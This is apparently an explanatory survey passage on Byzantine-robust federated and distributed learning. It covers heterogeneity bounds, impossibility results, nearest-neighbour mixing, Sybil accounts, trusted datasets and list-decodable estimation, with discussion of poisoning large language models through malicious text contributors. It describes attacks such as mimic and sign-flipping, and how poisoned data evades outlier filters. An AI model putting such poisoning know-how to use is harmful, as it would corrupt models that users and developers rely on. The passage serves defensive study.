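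Now five Byzantine users also claim to prefer Williams. Training ends at $p = 0.6$ with a plain average and at 0.67 with a trimmed mean that drops five values at each end. The coordinate-wise median is always $p - 1$, because 15 of the 25 users send that value, so it pushes $p$ towards 1. The median would also push $p$ towards 1 without any Byzantine users if 13 of 25 honest users preferred Williams.

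### G, B and the heterogeneity floor

Let $Q_i$ be the loss of honest user $i$, and let $Q$ now stand for the average of the honest users' losses. *Robust Distributed Learning* measures how much the users differ with two constants, $G$ and $B$, such that for every $\theta$

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|\nabla Q_i(\theta) - \nabla Q(\theta)\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\|\nabla Q(\theta)\|^2.$$

The constant $G$ accounts for disagreement that remains even where the average gradient is zero. In the tennis example, the variance of the honest gradients is $\frac14$ for every $\theta$, so $G = \frac12$ and $B = 0$.

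$B$ covers disagreement that grows with the average gradient. Suppose one user has the loss $\frac12\theta^2$ and another has a loss that doesn't depend on $\theta$. Their gradients are $\theta$ and 0, with average $\theta/2$ and variance $\theta^2/4$. No fixed $G$ can bound this variance for all $\theta$, but it always equals the squared average gradient, so $G = 0$ and $B = 1$ are enough. Disagreement can grow this way in ordinary least-squares regression, which is why *Robust Distributed Learning* rejects the older assumption that $G$ alone is enough.

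The two constants lead directly to an error floor. Let every honest user send its exact gradient, and write the server's step as $R = \nabla Q(\theta) + e$. By the definition of $\kappa$, $\|e\|^2 \le \kappa(G^2 + B^2\|\nabla Q(\theta)\|^2)$. With learning rate $1/L$, the smoothness inequality becomes

$$Q(\theta - R/L) \le Q(\theta) - \frac{1}{2L}\Big((1-\kappa B^2)\|\nabla Q(\theta)\|^2 - \kappa G^2\Big).$$

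If $\kappa B^2 < 1$, adding up $T$ rounds gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\nabla Q(\theta_t)\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2} + \frac{2L\,(Q(\theta_1)-Q^*)}{(1-\kappa B^2)\,T}.$$

The second term goes to zero with more rounds, and the first is the heterogeneity floor. Ruan and colleagues prove a bound with the same floor, up to constants, for stochastic gradients with local momentum. Momentum removes the floor of order $\kappa\sigma^2$ caused by sampling noise, but not the heterogeneity floor, because averaging a user's gradients over time doesn't remove the differences between users' data. They also construct, for each $\kappa$, a rule with which training ends at a squared gradient of the same order as the heterogeneity floor.

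A better algorithm could avoid that particular rule, but no algorithm can avoid the floor altogether. According to *Robust Distributed Learning*, $(f, \varepsilon)$-resilience for the average honest loss requires

$$\frac fn < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2.$$

If a rule had the smallest possible coefficient, $\kappa = f/(n-2f)$, the floor in the upper bound would be exactly four times this limit. The table gives that floor for 25 users, as a multiple of $G^2$.

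| Byzantine users | $B = 0$ | $B = 1$ | $B^2 = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.045 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 8.0 | no guarantee |
| 11 | 3.7 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

### Why fewer Byzantine users are enough to break training

A simplified version of the proof shows where $1/(2+B^2)$ comes from. Divide the users into three groups. The $f$ users in the first group have the loss $\frac12\|\theta - z\|^2$ and want the parameters to be $z$. The $f$ users in the second have the loss $\frac12\|\theta\|^2$ and want them to be zero. The remaining $n - 2f$ users are honest but indifferent, and their gradient is always zero. (The full proof gives them slightly curved losses.)

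The server can't tell whether the first or second group is Byzantine. The honest average gradient is $\frac{f}{n-f}\theta$ in one case and $\frac{f}{n-f}(\theta - z)$ in the other, so at any $\theta$ it has length at least $\frac{f}{2(n-f)}\|z\|$ in one of them. Since $z$ can be arbitrarily long, no error bound is possible. In both cases, $G = 0$ and the variance of the honest gradients is $(n-2f)/f$ times the squared average. Setting $B^2 = (n-2f)/f$ and solving for the Byzantine share gives $f/n = 1/(2+B^2)$.

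Indifferent users don't help the honest majority. If 24 users are split equally into honest users who care about the outcome, honest users who are indifferent to it, and liars, then two thirds of the users are honest, but half the informative messages are false, and no algorithm can work in that case.

*Robust Distributed Learning* also reports a test with ten honest users, who each held a single class of MNIST digits, and one to nine Byzantine users, who flipped the signs of their gradients. Training failed with all four robust rules when there were four or more Byzantine users, which is when their share exceeded a quarter. The theory can explain this threshold, since a tolerated share of one quarter corresponds to $B^2 = 2$. But the rules in the test don't have the smallest possible $\kappa$, so a rule with a smaller $\kappa$ might have tolerated more attackers.

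### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues correct the weakness of Krum and the medians against rare Byzantine users with *nearest-neighbour mixing*. The server first replaces each vector with the average of the $n - f$ vectors closest to it, including itself, and then applies its usual rule.

Each of these averages leaves out only $f$ vectors, so any two of them share most of their vectors if $f$ is small. The averaging therefore brings the honest vectors closer together before the rule is applied. In the tennis example with five Byzantine users, the 20 nearest neighbours of a Williams supporter are 15 Williams supporters and five Federer supporters, and their average is $p - 0.75$. A Federer supporter's nearest neighbours are ten Williams supporters and ten Federer supporters, and their average is $p - 0.5$. The median of the mixed vectors is $p - 0.75$, so training ends at $p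 = 0.75$ instead of moving towards 1.

If the original rule has coefficient $\kappa$, the combination has a coefficient of at most

$$\kappa' = \frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

With mixing, the proven coefficient is of order $f/n$, the best possible order, as long as the Byzantine share stays below one half by a fixed margin, but the constant is large. For 25 users, mixing lowers the proven coefficient of the geometric median only if $f$ is 1 or 2. At $f = 5$, it raises the coefficient from 7.1 to 16. The trimmed mean already has the optimal order without mixing, and mixing makes its proven coefficient worse for every $f$.

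Mixing does much better in experiments. Allouah and colleagues trained on MNIST with 17 users, four of them Byzantine, and very unequal class shares. They ran five attacks, including *mimic*, in which Byzantine users copy an honest user and so give its data too much weight. The table shows the highest accuracy each rule reached during a run, under the attack that hurt it most.

| Rule | Alone | With mixing |
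|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 70% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 75% |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 27% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 75% |

An older remedy, which averages the vectors in small random groups, reached 36% to 43% on the same measure. Without Byzantine users, plain averaging reached 98%, which is 19 percentage points higher than the best combination reached with them.

Some loss is unavoidable, since no rule can have $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. If 15 users support Williams and ten support Federer, the server can't determine whether five Williams supporters are lying, which would make the right answer 0.5, or five Federer supporters are, which would make it 0.75. Choosing the midpoint, 0.625, gives an error of 0.125 in both cases.

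### The impossibility argument of 2022

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove a general version of this for the average of vectors with length at most $\Delta$. They use the same construction as the limit on $\lambda$. For a vector $u$ of length 1, $n - f$ users send $-\Delta u$ and $f$ users send $+\Delta u$. If the $f$ users are Byzantine, the honest average is $-\Delta u$. If they are honest and $f$ of the others are Byzantine, it is $-\Delta u + \frac{2f}{n-f}\Delta u$. The server gives the same answer in both cases, so its error in one of them is at least half the distance between these averages, which is

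$$\frac{f}{n-f}\,\Delta.$$

(The bound in the published theorem is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt2$.) The error therefore grows in proportion to how much honest users may differ. With $n = 25$, $f = 5$ and $\Delta = \frac12$, the error is 0.125, as in the tennis example.

Estimating an average is a learning problem with quadratic losses, so some learning problems have the full error. Training a particular language model may or may not be one of them.

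The argument does not apply to homogeneous data because its second case places honest vectors $2\Delta$ apart. The server can rule that case out if it knows that honest users share a distribution and have plenty of data.

### One malicious user in a thousand

For a model with $10^{12}$ parameters and one malicious user in every thousand, El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that the squared error can't be brought below $10^6$. This assumes that $\Delta$ grows like $\sqrt d$, which makes it $10^6$ here. The error is then about $0.001 \cdot 10^6 = 1{,}000$, and its square is $10^6$.

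The arithmetic is right, but the large number comes entirely from the assumption about $\Delta$, since the theorem doesn't contain $d$. Vector lengths grow like $\sqrt d$ if a typical coordinate stays the same size as the model gets larger. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider this typical but don't support it with measured gradients. If the server limited every vector to a length of at most 1, the same theorem would give a squared error of $10^{-6}$ for the same model. In both cases, the error is 0.1% of the maximum allowed vector length.

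Whether 0.1% matters depends on how long the average gradient is. Early in training, honest users may mostly agree, and the average may be nearly as long as a single gradient. Near a stationary point, honest gradients largely cancel, so an error of $0.001\Delta$ can be longer than their average. For the tennis sentence with 1,000 users, the unavoidable error in $p$ is about 0.0005, which hardly anyone would notice.

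The problem is more worrying for rare topics. Suppose a million people contribute text, 1,000 of them are malicious, and only 500 honest people ever mention a certain small company. The malicious users then outnumber the honest ones two to one on that topic, although they are only 0.1% of all users. The honest people who never mention the company are like the indifferent users in the proof above. A topic that interests one user in a thousand corresponds to $B^2$ of about 1,000 and a tolerated share of about 0.1%. This version of the argument doesn't need vector lengths to grow with $\sqrt d$.

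### Why results for identical distributions can mislead

El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that learning can be made secure when users' data is homogeneous, but call this assumption "arguably dangerously unrealistic" for large models. They start from how much text these models need. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, and all books together have roughly $10^{13}$. A billion people who each write 300 words a day produce about $10^{15}$ words in a decade, 100 times as many as in all books. The training data of Google's 2022 Pathways Language Model was 50% social media conversations, 27% web pages, 13% books and 4% Wikipedia.

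The people who write this text don't all draw from the same distribution. Readers can often guess who wrote a message from its style alone, which would be impossible if everyone wrote alike. People also finish phrases such as "my name is" or "vaccines are" differently. These differences don't shrink as a user supplies more text. In image classification, by contrast, people mostly give the same picture the same label, so success on the usual image benchmarks is weak evidence of success on text.

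A false contribution is therefore hard to distinguish from an unusual honest one, and a rule that removes outliers may remove minority opinions and dialects first. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that even the average of honest users' contributions can be a bad target, since real people also write hate speech and spread misinformation. They argue more broadly that most Byzantine learning theory relies on identical distributions and so draws researchers' attention away from the systems people use.

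This is a good argument against applying the homogeneous guarantee to a model trained by the people who wrote its training text, but it doesn't apply equally to every way of training a large model.

### Shuffling the corpus

If a company shuffles its text before distributing it to its machines, the guarantee for homogeneous data covers broken or hijacked machines, no matter how much the text's writers differ.

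Shuffling does not protect against malicious authors, however. If 0.1% of the documents are malicious and each machine receives a million documents, every machine gets about 1,000 malicious ones, give or take about 30. All machines then compute honest gradients on about equally poisoned data, so a robust rule has no outliers to find. Shuffling can make matters worse if the company discards the record of who wrote what, because a server can limit one author's influence only if it knows which documents that author wrote. El-Mhamdi and colleagues mention traceable sources as an important security condition.

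### When different users share an optimum

The floor $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$ disappears if $G = 0$, meaning that all honest gradients become zero at the same parameters. Ruan and colleagues note that this can happen in over-parameterised models, which have enough parameters to fit everyone's data at once. Honest users' gradients may then differ widely early in training, but the differences shrink as the model approaches the common optimum.

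For convex losses, *Robust Distributed Learning* shows that one can take

$$G^2 = \frac{2}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|\nabla Q_i(\theta^*)\|^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad B^2 = \frac{2L_{\max}}{\mu} - 1,$$

where $\theta^*$ minimises the average loss, $L_{\max}$ is the largest smoothness constant of any honest user, and $\mu$ is the constant in the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. With a common optimum, $G$ is indeed zero. But if $L_{\max}/\mu$ is only 10, this formula gives $B^2 = 19$, and no algorithm can guarantee success on all problems with that $B$ unless fewer than one user in 21 is Byzantine. The actual $B$ of a given problem may be smaller.

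Known rules have a larger $\kappa$ than the minimum, so their limit on $B^2$ is even stricter. For the trimmed mean with five Byzantine users out of 25, the proven $\kappa$ is 2.7, so the convergence bound above applies only if $B^2$ is below about 0.37.

A common optimum is plausible when users ask different questions but would agree on the right answers, as when one user photographs cats and another dogs. A common optimum is impossible in the tennis example, because no value of $p$ satisfies both groups and $G$ stays at $\frac12$ however large the model is. If the text before the sentence reveals who is writing, a large model could learn to give each person their own answer, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues regard as a threat to privacy.

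### Sharing only part of the model

Users can also stop trying to agree on everything. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, split the model into a shared representation, which turns an input into a list of features, and a personal head, a linear layer that turns the features into that user's answer. In each round, every honest user does the following:

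1. It fits its own head to a fresh batch of its data, using the current representation.
2. It computes the gradient for the representation on a second fresh batch and updates its local momentum.
3. It sends only this momentum, which the server combines with a robust rule.

If the representation is right and each head fits its user, the remaining errors are only random noise, so all honest users agree that the representation needs no further change. Splitting the model gives them a common optimum, which they lack with a single model. In the tennis example, Williams supporters and Federer supporters could share the same representation of tennis and still get different answers.

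Toso and colleagues prove a bound on the gradient for the representation that has no permanent term for differences between users, and every term it does have shrinks with more rounds or larger batches. The proof assumes $f < n/2$ and also requires $\kappa$ to be below a threshold, which in practice means few Byzantine users. It further assumes that one representation suits all honest users and that training starts and stays close to it. The bound also contains the number of shared parameters divided by one user's batch size, so for a large network it is small only with very large batches.

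They tested the method on CIFAR-10, with 50 honest and 5 Byzantine users per round and two classes of images per user. Under the *mimic* attack with mixing and Krum, accuracy on each user's own kind of data rose from 46% with a single model to 88% with personal heads. But a personal head only has to distinguish two classes, and guessing would be right about half the time, so much of the gain might appear without any attack. The results on FEMNIST, where each user has one writer's characters, are better evidence. Accuracy rose by about 19 to 22 percentage points, and under *mimic* it stayed near 90% even with only ten honest users and five Byzantine ones.

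The method protects the shared part and lets each user keep its own answers. It doesn't help an organisation that wants one public model, because someone still has to decide how that model completes the sentence.

### When fake accounts outnumber people

All these methods need more honest users than Byzantine ones. On an online service, however, each account counts as a user, and one person can open thousands of accounts, which is known as a Sybil attack. El-Mhamdi and colleagues report that Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. Those removals were spread over a whole year, so fake accounts may not have outnumbered real ones at any one time, but the total does show how easy they are to create. An attacker facing 1,000 honest users needs only 1,000 accounts to defeat every algorithm that relies on the messages alone.

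Identity checks are meant to restore an honest majority by allowing each person only one account. Suppose 1,000 honest people and 10,000 fake accounts apply, and all the honest people pass. The check has to reject more than 90% of the fake accounts for honest users to be a majority, and more than 95% if the honest users differ with $B = 1$. The earlier guarantees then apply again, provided the data meet their conditions.

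Relying on verified accounts to keep honest users in the majority assumes that most people are honest and that attackers can't buy or steal many of those accounts. Methods that use each user's history also need identities to stay fixed during training. If strict checks exclude people without official documents, the model learns from a different population, and the robust rule can't correct for that.

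### A small trusted dataset

A server with some clean data of its own can tolerate a Byzantine majority. A small clean dataset alone gives a poor estimate of a gradient with many coordinates, so Liu, Huang and colleagues combine it with the users' gradients in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*.

Their method relies on the fact that a large group of liars can move the average far in some direction only by increasing the variance in that direction. In each round, the server takes these steps:

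1. It discards extremely long vectors.
2. It finds the directions in which the remaining vectors vary most. If the variance is above a threshold in too many directions, it removes vectors that lie far out in them, choosing at random but favouring the most extreme, and checks again.
3. In the few directions with the most variance, it uses the gradient from its clean data. In all other directions, it uses the average of the remaining users.

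Let $h$ be the honest share of users, $N$ the number of clean data points, and $s$ the noise of a single data point in any one direction. If the Byzantine users are a random subset of all users, the error of the combined gradient is at most of order

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt h}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N} + \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\right).$$

If attackers can choose whom to corrupt after seeing the honest gradients, $hm$ replaces $m$ in the formula. Liu and colleagues prove lower bounds of the same order. With 20% honest users and 50 clean points, the formula gives an error of $0.32s$ when local datasets are very large. Using only the 50 points would give an error of about $1.4s$ for a model with 100 parameters, and the difference grows with the number of parameters.

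A trusted dataset can replace the honest majority, but for a fixed $N$ the gradient is no longer guaranteed to become arbitrarily small, however much data the users hold. The trusted data must come from the same distribution as the honest users' data and be unknown to the attacker. The number of users must be at least of order $d/h$, which is about five million for a million parameters and 20% honest users.

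Liu and colleagues tested the method with 500 users, 400 of them Byzantine, and 50 clean data points. It did about as well as earlier methods on artificial regression problems with 20 parameters, and clearly better on those with 100. It generally did better on MNIST too, although the network had about 25,000 parameters, far more than the theory allows for 500 users. The attackers only sent random vectors or flipped the signs of their gradients. Neither attack was designed to get past this filter, so the tests don't show how the method performs against an attacker who knows the filter.

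When honest users disagree, whoever chooses a trusted dataset also chooses whose data count as normal. Fifty trusted completions of the tennis sentence would estimate $p$ to within about 0.07, but the choice of the 50 writers would largely determine that estimate.

### A list of candidate models

Without trusted data, the server can still narrow the possibilities to a short list. If 20% of users are honest, the other 80% can form four groups of the same size, each behaving exactly as honest users with a different distribution would. The server cannot tell which of the five groups is honest, but it can return one candidate for each, and one of the five will be right.

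This approach is called *list-decodable* estimation. Liu and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Diakonikolas and colleagues that returns a list of order $1/h$ candidates for the mean, at least one of which is within order $1/\sqrt h$ standard deviations of the true mean. The method needs honest vectors that cluster around a common mean. If honest users fall into several groups, the list may contain one candidate per group and none near the average over all honest users.

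If the server kept five candidate gradients in every round and followed each of them, it would have almost ten million models after ten rounds. It therefore has to choose among them in each round, or apply the method once to finished models that users trained on their own. The second option is difficult for neural networks, since two networks can behave alike but have very different parameters.

Someone must also choose among the candidate models. The vote that Yi and colleagues use to decide between two models doesn't work here, because Byzantine users now have most of the votes. A server with clean data can test the candidates, but according to Liu and colleagues, this needs more clean data than their direct method. With 50 labelled images, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of about four percentage points. A test of that size would easily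 expose a model that only guesses, but it could easily miss a candidate that is two points worse than the best one, and it would almost certainly miss a backdoor.
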